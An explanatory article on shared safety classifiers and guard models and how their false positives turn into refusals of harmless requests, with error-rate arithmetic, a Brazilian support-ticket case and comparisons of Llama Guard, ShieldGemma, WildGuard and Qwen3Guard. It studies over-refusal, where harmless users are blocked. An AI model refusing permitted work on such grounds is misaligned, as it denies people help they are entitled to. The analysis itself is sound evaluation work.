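# Shared safety classifiers and guard models: how one classifier's errors become refusals in many products

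## How a guard model's verdict becomes a refusal

A guard model is an AI model used only to label prompts or responses as safe or unsafe. It runs alongside the answering model, which writes the replies in a chatbot, writing tool or customer-service window. The answering model normally has its own safety training and refuses many harmful requests. The guard model adds a separate check, which the company behind the product can adjust or swap without retraining anything.

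Many companies do not build that check themselves. Anyone can download Meta's Llama Guard, Google's ShieldGemma or the Allen Institute for AI's WildGuard and run it on their own machines. OpenAI instead runs a classifier on its own servers and offers free access through its moderation API. Developers send it text or images, and it returns flags and scores. The deployer, meaning the company or developer that puts such a classifier into a product, decides what happens to a flagged message. In the vendors' sample code, the product refuses it.

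### From prompt to refusal

OpenAI's tutorial *How to use the moderation API* (2024) shows, with working code, how a classifier's verdict becomes a refusal. The product sends the user's prompt to the classifier, which computes a score for each category of harm. The score is a number between 0 and 1 that rises with the classifier's confidence that the content belongs in that category. Each category has a threshold above which content is flagged. If every score stays below its threshold, the prompt goes on to the answering model. If any score exceeds its threshold, the product returns a message that the developer wrote in advance instead of a reply from the answering model. In the tutorial, this message is an apology that "your input has been flagged as inappropriate" and a request to rephrase.

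If a prompt passes, the model's response goes through the same check. If the check flags the response, the user gets a separate fixed message instead: "Sorry, we're not permitted to give this answer." OpenAI tried the code on three prompts. A user who said they would kill for a cup of coffee got advice on finding a café. The input check blocked a user who said they wanted to hurt some people and asked how. A request to describe a scene from a violent movie passed the input check, but the output check flagged the model's response, so the user got the fixed message.

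Amazon's cloud platform for AI models works in the same order. According to AWS's *How Amazon Bedrock Guardrails works*, the deployer configures a "blocked message", and when a prompt fails the check, the platform returns that message and discards the call to the model. The deployer pays only for the check when a prompt is blocked, but for both the check and the model when a response is blocked. NVIDIA's *Llama-Guard Integration* shows how to add Llama Guard to the NeMo Guardrails toolkit with a few lines of configuration. If the check returns "not allowed", the bot refuses and processing stops.

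Waiting for the classifier delays every reply, so some products run the classifier and the answering model at the same time and cancel the answer if the classifier flags the request. The deployer may then pay for text that nobody reads. Checking is harder when a product shows a response while the model is still writing it. The gateway in Redpanda's *Agentic Data Plane*, software that sits between applications and models, holds back each batch of text until the check clears it. If a batch fails, the user gets the fixed message and the stream ends, but the earlier batches stay on the screen.

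OpenAI's current developer guide describes a newer option that leaves more to the developer. The answering model generates as usual, and moderation scores for the prompt and response arrive with the text. The guide advises developers to treat the scores as signals for their own policy, "not as an automatic blocking decision". Yet the code in OpenAI's 2024 tutorial blocks whenever a single true-or-false field, "flagged", is true, so a developer who copies it gets the automatic blocking that the guide warns against.

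### Guard blocks and model refusals

A refusal in such a product can come from the guard or from the answering model. In a guard block, the classifier's flag triggers a fixed message that replaces the answering model's response. In a model refusal, the answering model receives the prompt and writes the refusal itself, as it was trained to do. Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026) point out in *0%, 45%, or 99%* that one prompt cannot produce both when the guard checks prompts first, because the model never receives a blocked prompt. The operator can therefore count the two separately by searching the stored replies for the exact text of the fixed message.

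The user has no such records, and the wording of a refusal seldom shows what produced it. The default English message in NVIDIA's *Content Safety* is "I'm sorry, I can't respond to that." For *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) sent 200 harmful prompts to each of 16 models. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, gave no reason in 92% of its refusals, and 72% of those were the same sentence: "I'm sorry, I can't assist with that request." A reader could not tell from the wording that NVIDIA's message comes from a line in a configuration file and that a language model wrote the other.

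Sometimes the labelling adds to the confusion. *Use Bedrock Guardrails with the /messages and /prompt endpoints*, documentation from the business software maker Infor, includes a sample reply to a blocked prompt. The reply's text is "Blocked due to policy violation." and its model field reads "CLAUDE", although the record lists zero input and output tokens (the units of text that a model processes). Further down, the record lists a guardrail intervention in the violence category. The developer can see all of this, but a customer who sees only the text may well blame Claude.

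Researchers outside the companies have also had to guess whether a refusal came from the model. In *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About*, Noels, Bied and colleagues (2025) asked 14 systems about political figures and sorted the refusals into error messages, canned refusals and generated ones. A canned refusal looks like the model's own message, but the researchers take it to be preset text because the same wording appears in response to many different questions. The test is sensible, but GPT-4o repeated one sentence about a hundred times in Li and colleagues' data, which suggests that the test could mistake a model's own repeated wording for preset text.

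It is easier to guess whether a classifier triggered a refusal when the model is newer. Most of the 16 newer models that Li and colleagues tested usually gave a reason for refusing, and 55% of refusals included an offer to help with something else. A bare one-line refusal from a recent model is therefore a hint that a classifier triggered it. This is only a hint, because the deployer can write anything into the fixed message, including a polite explanation.

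Explaining the purpose of a request can help when the answering model has refused it, but when a guard model has blocked it, the explanation helps only if it changes the classifier's score. Switching to a product with a different answering model doesn't help if the same classifier screens its requests.

### Counting the errors

Whether a classifier's verdict is right depends on its taxonomy, the list of harm categories and definitions it applies. OpenAI's moderation API has 13 categories, including harassment, hate, self-harm and violence, and it defines violence as "Content that depicts death, violence, or physical injury." A classifier makes an error when it flags content that is harmless under its taxonomy, which is a false positive, or lets harmful content through.

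Suppose that a product receives 100 requests, of which 10 are harmful.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests | 9 | 1 | 10 |
| Harmless requests | 8 | 82 | 90 |
| Total | 17 | 83 | 100 |

Recall is the share of harmful content that the classifier flags, here 9 of 10, or 90%. The false positive rate is the share of harmless content that it flags, 8 of 90, or about 9%. Precision is the share of flagged content that is harmful, 9 of 17, or about 53%. So although the first two figures seem good, almost half of the classifier's refusals would go to people who asked for nothing harmful.

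These rates are realistic. *TRACE* (2026), a benchmark comparing 18 guard models, found that PolyGuard-8B missed 9.58% of unsafe prompts and flagged 9.11% of safe ones, and describes both rates as low.

Precision also depends on who is asking. If *h* is the share of requests that are harmful, then

precision = (recall × *h*) / (recall × *h* + false positive rate × (1 − *h*)).

With *h* at 10%, this gives the 53% above. With *h* at 1%, the same classifier's precision falls to about 9%, so roughly ten of every eleven refusals block a harmless request. A help desk for business software probably receives an even smaller share of harmful requests. Benchmarks often contain safe prompts that look dangerous, so the false positive rate on ordinary support tickets may be well below 9%, which would raise precision. But when almost all traffic is harmless, even a low false positive rate can produce more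 wrong refusals than right ones. Checking the response as well as the prompt gives the classifier a second chance to wrongly flag each harmless exchange.

The deployer can trade one kind of error for the other by moving the threshold. A higher threshold blocks fewer harmless requests but lets more harmful ones through. *How to use the moderation API* says that false positives annoy customers and make the assistant seem less helpful, while misses can do lasting harm to the company. *No Free Lunch with Guardrails* (2025) calls the misses "residual risk" and uses "usability loss" for both the wrongful blocks and the delay that the check adds. It argues that eliminating residual risk is infeasible because language is ambiguous.

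OpenAI chose its thresholds to balance precision and recall for its own uses, and it recommends that developers build a labelled test set to find the thresholds that suit theirs. A creative writing site, for example, might tolerate higher scores on sensitive topics. OpenAI leans towards caution in its own testing tool for developers. In the help page *Why are Playground outputs misclassified as unsafe?*, it accepts that some safe text will get a warning because this reduces the risk of missing something harmful.

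### A time clock in Brazil

A developer described a false positive of this kind in the OpenAI forum thread *Dealing with Moderation API False Positives*, which was last active in November 2025 according to the forum's index. The developer was building a support-ticket bot for a company in Brazil. GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, wrote the answers, but the moderation API checked every customer message first, and the product blocked any message the API flagged.

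A customer wrote that the time clock had not registered some employees who clocked in that day. The message used "bateram", the ordinary Portuguese verb for clocking in, which also means "they beat", as in beating someone up. The classifier gave the message a violence score of 35.6% and flagged it. The developer sent the same sentence to ChatGPT and to the API for OpenAI's answering models, and neither flagged it. The customer's message never reached the answering model, though nothing suggests that the model would have refused it.

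A score of 35.6% is odd grounds for a refusal. OpenAI's *Upgrading the Moderation API with our new multimodal moderation model* (2024), which launched this classifier, describes the scores as calibrated, meaning that they represent the probability that content violates the policy. On that reading, the message was more likely harmless than not. The classifier still flagged it, evidently because the threshold for violence is lower than 35.6%. In another thread, *Understanding category_scores moderation values*, a developer reported an image that failed for violence at 35.0%, and a second forum member complained that OpenAI does not publish the thresholds. The launch post also reports that the classifier does better in Portuguese than its predecessor did in English, but better results across a whole test set may not help with one common idiom.

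The developer fixed this by ignoring the flag and blocking only messages with at least one category score above 50%. The time-clock ticket now passes, but so does any truly violent message that scores between the old threshold and 50%. The developer didn't say how many such messages there were. The new rule also applies the same threshold to all 13 categories, so it treats sexual content involving minors as leniently as violence, which few deployers would choose if they thought about it. Another forum member suggested running OpenAI's older text classifier as well, which did not flag the sentence, and blocking a message only when both classifiers flag it.

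This account comes from one developer, who does not name the company or say how many other customers met the same refusal. The developer's explanation, that the verb has a double meaning, is only a good guess. The flag itself is better supported, because the forum member who suggested the second classifier ran the sentence through the API and got the same result.

The problem is not limited to Portuguese. In *False positive*, another thread on the forum, Hawkes reported that the same classifier flagged "Is elimination the easiest method here?", a question about solving equations, for self-harm and violence. The developer had sent the question without the earlier messages in the conversation, and the result improved when they were included.

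The classifier behind both reports is an OpenAI model from September 2024. OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) shows that the company still offered it in June 2026. A payroll app or scheduling assistant that sends the Brazilian customer's sentence to that classifier, and blocks whatever it flags, would probably refuse the sentence too, whichever model writes the app's answers. The developer in Brazil noticed the error and changed a setting in one product, but hundreds of others could be running the same step with the same classifier.

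## How the most widely reused classifiers reach their verdicts

A deployer who installs a ready-made classifier also adopts its makers' decisions. The makers wrote a list of harms, and people or another AI model labelled thousands of examples as safe or unsafe. The classifier learned to reproduce those labels, so many of its false positives come from how the makers worded a category or chose their examples.

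All the classifiers described here began as language models, which learn to predict the next token of a text. Their makers then fine-tuned them, or trained them further, on the labelled examples. OpenAI altered its model to output scores instead of words. The others still write text, and their verdict is a word such as "unsafe" or "Yes".

### OpenAI's moderation model: one score per category

The classifier that flagged the Brazilian support ticket descends from a model that Markov, Zhang and colleagues (2022) described in *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World*. They took a small GPT model and replaced its final layer, which normally picks the next word, with eight small networks, one per category. Each network scores its category independently, so one message can score high for both hate and violence.

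OpenAI wrote its own taxonomy, with five main categories (sexual content, hate, violence, self-harm and harassment) and three more for the most severe content. The labelling rules leave some room for context. For example, sex education does not count as sexual content, and the rules allow quoting hate speech to comment on it. But "I will kill you" counts as violence, although Markov and colleagues accept that the sentence may be unobjectionable in fiction. The classifier receives only the text that the developer sends, so it is unlikely to distinguish a line of dialogue from a threat unless the developer includes the rest of the scene.

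Harmful messages are rare, so examples are hard to collect. Only 0.04% of the user prompts that OpenAI sampled involved self-harm, and 0.017% involved hateful threats. OpenAI therefore used active learning, in which the current version of the model helps choose which messages people label next. The model scores a large random sample of customers' traffic. Annotators then label some messages picked at random, some with high scores, and some with scores close to 0.5, where the model is least certain. About 40% of the messages chosen this way were harmful, compared with 3.4% of a random sample. OpenAI's own auditors checked part of the annotators' work and rewrote the instructions where the two groups disagreed.

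The model also learned misleading associations between hate and certain words and symbols from real traffic and public datasets. An early version classified "black women." as hateful with high confidence. It did the same with "all immigrants.", probably because 17 of the 21 training examples containing that phrase were hateful. Even the "#" sign raised the hate score, likely because many of the hateful examples were tweets.

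To correct this, the team added 69,000 artificial sentences built from templates such as "[subject] is selfish". They labeled a sentence hateful if its subject was a group of people and safe if it was an object, such as a black blanket. This helped, but Markov and colleagues say they could not remove the problem entirely, and the word "gay" might still raise a text's hate score. They also note that much of their data came from a US context and that only about 5% of the training examples were not in English.

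OpenAI has since replaced that model with the current one, which builds on GPT-4o. OpenAI's June 2026 document for developers rates it on each category by AUPRC, the area under the precision-recall curve. To draw the curve, a tester lowers the threshold step by step and plots precision against recall. Lowering the threshold raises recall and usually lowers precision. The area is roughly the average precision across all levels of recall. A perfect classifier gets 1, and one that scores at random would get about the share of harmful examples in the test set, so rare categories tend to have lower values.

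| Category | AUPRC (text) | Accepts images |
|---|---|---|
| Sexual | 0.950 | Yes |
| Violence | 0.875 | Yes |
| Sexual, involving minors | 0.872 | No |
| Self-harm | 0.841 | Yes |
| Harassment | 0.832 | No |
| Self-harm, intent | 0.826 | Yes |
| Violence, graphic | 0.822 | Yes |
| Hate | 0.790 | No |
| Illicit | 0.747 | No |
| Illicit, violent | 0.725 | No |
| Hate, threatening | 0.711 | No |
| Self-harm, instructions | 0.673 | Yes |
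| Harassment, threatening | 0.637 | No |

The 2022 and 2026 documents link to the same public test set, so their scores can be roughly compared. The score for violence rose from 0.74 to 0.88 and the score for harassment from 0.62 to 0.83, while the score for hate stayed at about 0.79. The newer scores date from September 2024, when OpenAI released the model and ran these tests, and it has not added later results.

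The "illicit" categories did not exist in 2022. OpenAI's definition covers advice on how to commit illicit acts and gives "how to shoplift" as its example. A shop manager who wants to know how to spot thieves could easily type something similar.

A deployer can't work out from these figures how many harmless messages the flag will block, because AUPRC covers every possible threshold and the flag uses the one OpenAI chose. Performance at a single threshold can be very different from what the AUPRC suggests. Inan, Upasani and colleagues (2023) at Meta tested an earlier version of OpenAI's classifier for their paper *Llama Guard*. Its AUPRC on their prompts was a respectable 0.764, but at a threshold of 0.5 it caught only 25% of the harmful ones.

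### Llama Guard: the taxonomy as part of the input

Inan and colleagues criticized moderation APIs like OpenAI's mainly because each enforced one fixed policy and none distinguished between what a user asks and what an AI model answers. Their own classifier, the first Llama Guard, was a version of Meta's Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). Each request to it includes the policy to apply.

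The input to Llama Guard has four parts: an instruction to assess either the user's messages or the AI model's, a numbered list of harm categories with descriptions, the conversation, and the required format of the answer. Llama Guard's first token is either "safe" or "unsafe". If it is "unsafe", a second line gives the codes of the violated categories. In the paper's example, a user asks how to buy a tiger in America and the assistant suggests stealing one from a zoo. Llama Guard labels the question "safe" and the answer "unsafe", with the code O3 for criminal planning.

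Before a language model writes a token, it computes a probability for every token it could write. The score is the probability that the first token is "unsafe". A product that uses only the written word gets whichever of "safe" and "unsafe" is more probable, which amounts to a threshold of about 0.5. To use any other threshold, the deployer has to read the probability.

At a threshold of 0.5, Llama Guard had a precision of 88% and a recall of 86% on Meta's own test prompts. Just over half the prompts in Meta's dataset are safe, so the false positive rate works out to about 11%. The test conditions were close to ideal, since the same people had labelled the training and test examples under the same rules.

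Meta wrote those rules too. The original taxonomy had six categories: violence and hate, sexual content, weapons, controlled substances, self-harm, and criminal planning. For examples, Meta took users' opening messages from a public dataset by the AI company Anthropic and had one of its Llama models write replies. Meta's in-house red team, which usually tries to provoke AI models into misbehaving, labelled the resulting 13,997 prompts and replies.

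During training, the researchers sometimes deleted the violated category from the list and changed the label to "safe", so that the model would learn to apply only the listed categories. A deployer can therefore remove a category or write a new one. Later policy-following classifiers extend this idea much further.

Under one rule in Meta's taxonomy, if a user expresses an intent to harm themselves, any reply that does not link to health resources counts as a violation, "even if entirely supportive". A product that blocks flagged replies could therefore replace a kind and sensible answer with a fixed apology. The classifier would be applying the rule correctly, so this would not count as a false positive under the taxonomy. The dataset also contained only 96 responses in the self-harm category, so the model had few examples from which to learn what counts as a violation.

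Meta has replaced this model three times.

| Version | Base model | Categories | Languages | Images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard (2023) | Llama 2, 7 billion parameters | 6, written by Meta | English | No |
| Llama Guard 2 (2024) | Llama 3, 8 billion | 11, based on MLCommons | English | No |
| Llama Guard 3 (2024) | Llama 3 series, 1, 8 or 11 billion | 14, based on MLCommons | 8 | 11-billion version only |
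| Llama Guard 4 (2025) | Llama 4 Scout, cut down to 12 billion | 14, based on MLCommons | 8 | Yes |

Starting with the second version, Meta based Llama Guard's categories on a taxonomy from MLCommons, an industry consortium that runs AI benchmarks. Meta hoped to encourage a common industry standard, according to Microsoft's *Llama Guard 3 8B*, a catalogue page that reproduces Meta's model card. On Meta's internal test, the second version's F1, which combines precision and recall, was 0.915, against 0.665 for the original, according to Featherless AI's *Meta Llama Guard 2 8B*. Some of that gain probably comes from the change of taxonomy, because the original was never trained on the new categories.

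The third version added languages, and Mozilla.ai's documentation page *Llama Guard* lists English, French, German, Hindi, Italian, Portuguese, Spanish and Thai. The page also describes code interpreter abuse, the last of the 14 categories. Defamation, elections and specialised advice are now categories too, and none of the three appeared in 2023. Specialised advice seems likely to cause false positives, since it covers medical, legal and financial questions that people ask for good reasons.

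Llama Guard 3 also has a version for images. Its model card, reproduced in Microsoft's *Llama Guard 3 11B Vision*, reports lower recall and more false positives on prompts than on responses, and attributes the difference to the ambiguity of prompts. It is often unclear from a question what the person wants to do with the answer, but a response can be judged by whether it contains dangerous instructions. Deployers who check prompts before the answering model sees them are therefore using the classifier for the harder task.

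Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats* presents Llama Guard 4 as the company's latest safeguard model. Meta built it from Llama 4 Scout, a model made of many specialised sub-networks ("experts"), only some of which run on any given token. Meta kept only the expert that always runs. According to Hugging Face's launch post, Meta then trained it on the human-labelled multilingual data from Llama Guard 3 and new examples containing up to five images. NVIDIA's *Llama-Guard-4-12B Overview* describes Llama Guard 4 as a classifier for both the prompts and the responses of models that handle images.

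Whether Llama Guard 4 is better than Llama Guard 3 depends on who tests it. On Meta's own test, the model card hosted by NVIDIA reports a recall of 69% and a false positive rate of 11% for English responses, with an F1 score 8 points higher than Llama Guard 3's. In the seven other languages, recall falls to 43% and the false positive rate to 3%.

The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025), by the Qwen team at the Chinese company Alibaba, found the opposite trend on public benchmarks. From Llama Guard 4's predecessor to Llama Guard 4, average F1 fell from 79.4 to 75.9 on English prompts and from 65.8 to 53.4 on responses in several languages. It also fell on English responses. The Qwen team was promoting a rival model, but it ran both versions on the same public datasets, which makes the comparison hard to dismiss. Upgrading will probably change the errors a deployer sees and may increase their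 number.

### ShieldGemma: one question for each policy

Google used a different method to produce a score. Its paper *ShieldGemma* (2024) describes three classifiers with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters, all built on the company's Gemma 2 models. The input contains the user's message and a single written policy, such as one against hate speech, and ends by asking whether the message violates that policy. The model has to begin its answer with "Yes" or "No".

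The classifier's score compares the probabilities of those two words:

score = (exp(LL(Yes)/T) + α) / (exp(LL(Yes)/T) + exp(LL(No)/T) + 2α)

LL is the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to each word. T and α are settings that pull the score towards 0.5 as they increase. Google used T = 1 and α = 0 in its tests, and the formula then reduces to

score = P(Yes) / (P(Yes) + P(No)).

If "Yes" has a probability of 0.3 and "No" has 0.6, the score is 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.6), or about 0.33. Dividing by the sum removes the effect of any other words the model might have written.

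The deployer runs the classifier four times to check a message against four policies. Google's overall verdict uses the highest of the scores, so each added policy gives a harmless message another chance to cross the threshold. If each check wrongly flagged 3% of harmless messages and the errors were unrelated, four checks would flag about 11%. In practice the errors overlap, so the combined rate is lower, but it can't be lower than the rate of the worst single check. The same arithmetic applies to the 13 categories in OpenAI's API.

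Google wrote the taxonomy of six harm types and reports results for its four main targets: sexually explicit content, hate speech, dangerous content and harassment. The full definitions include sensible exceptions, such as for medical terms and positive references to protected groups. The hate-speech policy in the paper's sample input is a single sentence that omits the exception for positive references, so the model must have learned it from the examples.

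Most of those examples came from Google's Gemini model. The team had it write prompts and responses for many combinations of harm, topic and type of text. One prompt, in the hate speech category, was for a report on how hot-headed and bossy head chefs are. Three human raters judged each example the team kept, and their majority verdict, rather than the category it was written for, determined its label.

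The team kept only 15,000 of about 134,000 texts, mostly ones an older Gemma model was unsure about, and used 10,500 of them for training. It then made copies that replaced one identity with another, such as a different religion, but kept the same label. These copies are meant to prevent the kind of error OpenAI had found with "black women."

The ShieldGemma team warns that its models' reading of the policies "may be overly conservative", meaning that they may flag too much, and advises deployers to adjust the threshold. *Benchmarking Open-Source Safety Guard Models* (Harsh, Sarmah and Pasquali, 2026), a later test of 14 guard models on 79,331 English texts, suggests the opposite. The smallest ShieldGemma had the highest precision, 82%, but caught only 45% of the harmful texts. The paper also calls this "conservative", but uses the word to mean that the model flags too little.

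The disagreement is partly about what counts as harmful. Harsh and colleagues counted profanity, but ShieldGemma's four main policies do not mention it, and the model flagged only 14% of the profane texts, compared with 96% of those on suicide and self-harm. *ShieldGemma 2* (2025) moderates images, so it does not replace the 2024 models for text.

### WildGuard: three answers at once

The Allen Institute for AI built WildGuard, a fine-tuned version of the 7-billion-parameter Mistral model, partly for researchers who study refusals. It gives three yes-or-no answers about an exchange: whether the prompt is harmful, whether the response is a refusal, and whether the response is harmful. *WildGuard* (Rao, Han and colleagues, 2024) gives the example "How to kill a Python process?", which is about stopping a computer program. A model might answer or needlessly refuse. A classifier that detects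 only harm would label both replies "safe", because both are harmless, and miss the needless refusal.

It does not name the category of harm, so a product that uses it can't tell the user which rule the message broke. The ShieldGemma paper also criticised it for giving a verdict without a probability, which leaves the deployer no threshold to adjust. A technically able deployer could still extract token probabilities from the downloaded model, as with Llama Guard.

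The training data, published by the institute as part of WildGuardMix, has 86,759 examples. The institute's taxonomy covers 13 kinds of harm under four headings: privacy, misinformation, harmful language and malicious uses. GPT-4 wrote most of the direct requests, both harmful and harmless. Some harmless requests resemble dangerous ones and are meant to reduce false positives. Examples include a question about the safest way to strike a match and one about the social security number of Captain Ahab from *Moby-Dick*. The team then rewrote many requests as jailbreaks, prompts that use tricks such as role play to get around a model's safety training. These included harmless requests, so that the classifier would not treat the tricks as proof of harm.

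GPT-4 also checked the labels of the synthetic examples. When people reviewed 500 of them, they agreed with GPT-4 on 92% of the prompts but only 82% of the responses. OpenAI's moderation API labeled another 1,888 prompts from real chatbot users. Rao and colleagues did not think these needed auditing, so WildGuard may have learned some of the API's mistakes. Human annotators also disagreed with one another. Three of them judged every item in the separate test set, and their agreement on whether a prompt was harmful was 0.55 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

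WildGuard did very well as a filter in the institute's own trial. Jailbreaks against the chat model Tulu 2 succeeded 79.8% of the time without a filter and 2.4% of the time with WildGuard. Refusals of harmless prompts rose from zero to 0.4%, or one prompt out of 250. A stricter filter, one of NVIDIA's Aegis guards, raised them to 16%. But the test prompts came from the same jailbreak-writing method as much of WildGuard's training data, so 0.4% is probably the low end of what a deployer would see.

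WildGuard looks stricter on other people's data. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* found that its verdicts fitted NVIDIA's Aegis dataset well but were too restrictive on OpenAI's, whose annotators had allowed more. The most plausible reason is the breadth of WildGuard's taxonomy. It includes misinformation and privacy violations, which OpenAI's labels don't cover, so a classifier trained to flag them will disagree with those labels. WildGuard seems to have no second version, but Harsh and colleagues still tested the 2024 model in 2026, and it ranked third of 14 for recall.

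### Broad categories and a third label

IBM's Granite Guardian works much like ShieldGemma. According to *Granite Guardian* (Padhi, Nagireddy and colleagues, 2024), the model outputs "Yes" or "No" for whether a risk is present, along with a probability. A deployer can check for a specific risk, such as violence or profanity, or use a general category called "harm". IBM wrote the taxonomy, drawing on its own catalogue of AI risks. Three paid annotators labelled each example in the human-labelled data, and all 18 annotators listed in the paper lived in the United States. The team added synthetic examples, particularly of jailbreaks.

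The general category is the likely source of false positives. IBM's guidelines told annotators to mark anything that was "unsafe by common-sense", even if it fitted none of the listed harms. The paper's examples of harmful prompts include "How can I figure out the pin code to a phone?", although people do forget their own codes. Its jailbreaking examples include a question about the rules people commonly use for their passwords. Padhi and colleagues present both as correct detections, but a phone repair service using the classifier would be unlikely to agree.

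To handle such borderline cases, the Qwen team gave Qwen3Guard a third label besides safe and unsafe, "controversial", for content whose harmfulness depends on the context or on the product's policy. The model was released in 2025 with 0.6, 4 or 8 billion parameters and supports 119 languages and dialects. The team wrote a taxonomy of nine categories, including one for false claims on politically sensitive topics and another for "unethical acts", which range from hate speech to insults. People labelled some of the 1.19 million training examples, and other Qwen models labelled the rest by vote. On a sample that people had also labelled, those models' F1 was above 0.9. A second variant classifies a response token by token while the answering model is still writing, so a product can stop the response partway through.

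No person decided which examples were controversial. The team split the training data into two halves and trained two models on the first half, changing the proportion of safe to unsafe examples so that one model flagged readily and the other rarely. Both models then labelled the second half. Where they agreed, the label stood, and where they disagreed, the example became "controversial". The team repeated the process with the halves swapped, then used a larger Qwen model to clean up the labels. (The report contradicts itself about which mix produces the stricter model, but this doesn't affect the method.)

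The method relies on the team's observation that when they doubled the share of safe examples in the training data, the model began to pass borderline content it had previously flagged. The same probably applies to the other classifiers. Roughly half the training prompts for Llama Guard and WildGuard are harmful, compared with only 3.4% of OpenAI's random sample of real traffic. Developers have a good reason to include so many harmful examples, since a model that saw only three in every hundred would learn little about the rarer harms. But this mix probably also makes the classifier flag borderline messages more often than its real traffic would justify.

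Qwen3Guard labels doubtful messages "controversial", and the deployer chooses whether to treat them as unsafe (strict mode) or safe (loose mode). Which mode scores better depends on the dataset. The largest model's F1 on OpenAI's dataset was 68.8 in strict mode and 81.3 in loose, while on NVIDIA's Aegis dataset it was 91.4 in strict mode and 76.0 in loose.

The Qwen team's headline average for Qwen3Guard on English prompts is 90.0, but it uses the better mode's score on each dataset. A deployer has to choose a mode without knowing which will do better. Using either mode for every dataset gives an average of about 86, slightly below the 87.0 of PolyGuard, a rival that Qwen3Guard is supposed to beat.

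Harsh and colleagues measured how this choice affects one classifier, the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard. When they counted "controversial" as safe, the model caught 46.75% of harmful texts, and 89% of the texts it flagged were harmful. When they counted "controversial" as unsafe, it caught 83.97% of harmful texts, but only 69% of the texts it flagged were harmful. These figures imply that the false positive rate rose from about 7% to about 46%.

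The 46% figure is much higher than would be normal in a product, because the "safe" texts in this test were unusually doubtful. They all came from a collection of internet text that another classifier, Google's Perspective API, had scored for toxicity, and texts scoring 0.5 or lower counted as safe. About four in five of them scored between 0.3 and 0.5. But the setting matters for doubtful messages, and its effect on them was larger than most differences between rival models. Qwen3Guard ranked first of 14 for recall in strict mode, which Harsh and colleagues chose, but would have ranked tenth in loose mode.

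## The case for sharing one open classifier

The simplest reason to share a classifier is that collecting and labelling examples for one takes a lot of work. When OpenAI launched its moderation API in 2022, it encouraged developers to call one accurate classifier rather than "build and maintain their own". It gave the example of Inworld, a company that could concentrate on making AI characters while OpenAI's classifier helped keep them appropriate for their audiences.

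Meta's *Announcing Purple Llama* (2023), the post that released Llama Guard, argues that people building AI systems can't deal with AI's risks "in a vacuum". It says open tools would "level the playing field" and standardise how developers handle safety.

ROOST (Robust Open Online Safety Tools), a nonprofit that launched in Paris in February 2025, calls safety tools a public good. Its founding partners include OpenAI, Google, Discord and Roblox, and it had raised more than $27 million for its first four years (ROOST, *Leading Technology Companies and Foundations Back New Initiative*, 2025). It grew out of the same group of people as the Columbia Convening on AI Openness and Safety, a meeting of more than 45 experts that Mozilla and Columbia University held in San Francisco in November 2024. Camille François, now ROOST's president, co-wrote *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (François, Péran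 and colleagues, 2025), which reports that the participants saw a pressing need for more open and interoperable tools.

None of these groups says that every product should run the same classifier, and the Convening also asked for decentralisation and cultural diversity. But a free classifier that is easy to install can end up in many products. Some of the arguments support a hosted service like OpenAI's, and others support a model whose weights (its parameters) anyone can download.

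### Cost

A team that builds its own classifier has to find harmful messages to train it on. At the 0.04% rate that OpenAI found for self-harm, someone labelling random messages would have to read about 250,000 to find 100 examples. Active learning made the search about 20 times more efficient for self-harm, but it needs a lot of traffic. In one experiment, Markov and colleagues had their model score 500,000 messages in each round to choose about 2,000 for labelling. Few start-ups have that much traffic, let alone trained annotators and auditors.

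The realistic alternative to a shared classifier is often no classifier. Shulruff, Wright and Lazarus (2025), in *Online Safety Depends on a Growing Trust and Safety Vendor Ecosystem*, write that before the early 2020s, young platforms usually lacked the money for safety tools and went without until they had grown. Mozilla's *ROOST* describes a similar problem among the start-ups, nonprofits and governments that now use AI. Even a mediocre classifier catches some harmful content, though it can also produce false positives that a product without a classifier would not have.

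Using a shared classifier saves less than it appears to. The deployer doesn't pay to train it but still has to find out how it behaves on the product's own traffic. François and colleagues say that the lack of standard tests leaves developers to run time-consuming evaluations themselves, and that a filter adds delay, memory use and maintenance. Researchers for the Atlantic Council's *Building Open Trust and Safety Tools* (2023) consulted about fifty people who handle abuse on online platforms and heard that many companies used Yahoo's free pornography detector only as a base for further customisation. Those companies had staff to customise it, but a team that chose a free classifier because it had no such staff will probably use it unchanged.

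Building a classifier has also become cheaper since 2022. François and colleagues point to a Google method that turns a language model into a custom classifier using a few hundred examples.

### Accuracy from pooled data

OpenAI also argued that its classifier was accurate, and its experiments show how much of that accuracy came from its customers' data. Markov and colleagues first trained the classifier on about 90,000 labelled public examples, then added 69,000 artificial sentences, and finally added 60,000 labelled messages from real traffic. They tested each version on other messages from that traffic. The scores are AUPRC, where 1 is perfect.

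| Category | Public examples | With artificial sentences added | With customers' messages added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual | 0.698 | 0.726 | 0.943 |
| Hate | 0.417 | 0.551 | 0.843 |
| Violence | 0.490 | 0.532 | 0.640 |
| Harassment | 0.258 | 0.326 | 0.453 |
| Self-harm | 0.063 | 0.086 | 0.621 |

A developer with only public data would get scores close to those in the first column. A special training method that also used 100,000 unlabelled customer messages improved the self-harm score, but only to 0.296 at most without labelled customer messages. This is good evidence for pooling, since few companies could have collected those messages on their own.

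But the test messages came from the same customers as the training messages, and most were in English, so a support desk in Brazil probably benefits much less from the pool. Accuracy here also partly means agreement with OpenAI's definitions. When Markov and colleagues compared their classifier with Google's Perspective API, OpenAI's was better at detecting hate on OpenAI's own test set, scoring 0.80 to Perspective's 0.69. Perspective scored higher, 0.98 to 0.93, on a set of comments labelled for toxicity, which is not a category in OpenAI's taxonomy. OpenAI's classifier also did better on two outside sets of hate speech, so its advantage in detecting hate was not only due to its definitions.

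The pooling argument mostly fails for open classifiers, because thousands of deployers could share one without pooling any data. A company that runs Llama Guard on its own machines doesn't have to send Meta any messages, and often runs it there for privacy. Meta doesn't learn about the classifier's mistakes unless someone reports them.

### Outside audit

Classifiers with open weights are easier to check. Anyone who downloads Llama Guard can run it on any text, change one word at a time and read the exact probability of each verdict. OpenAI, by contrast, withheld its test set of customers' messages for privacy and legal reasons, and in June 2026 it described the current model's training data only in general terms. François and colleagues point out that some closed services don't return probabilities, so testers can't calculate AUPRC for them.

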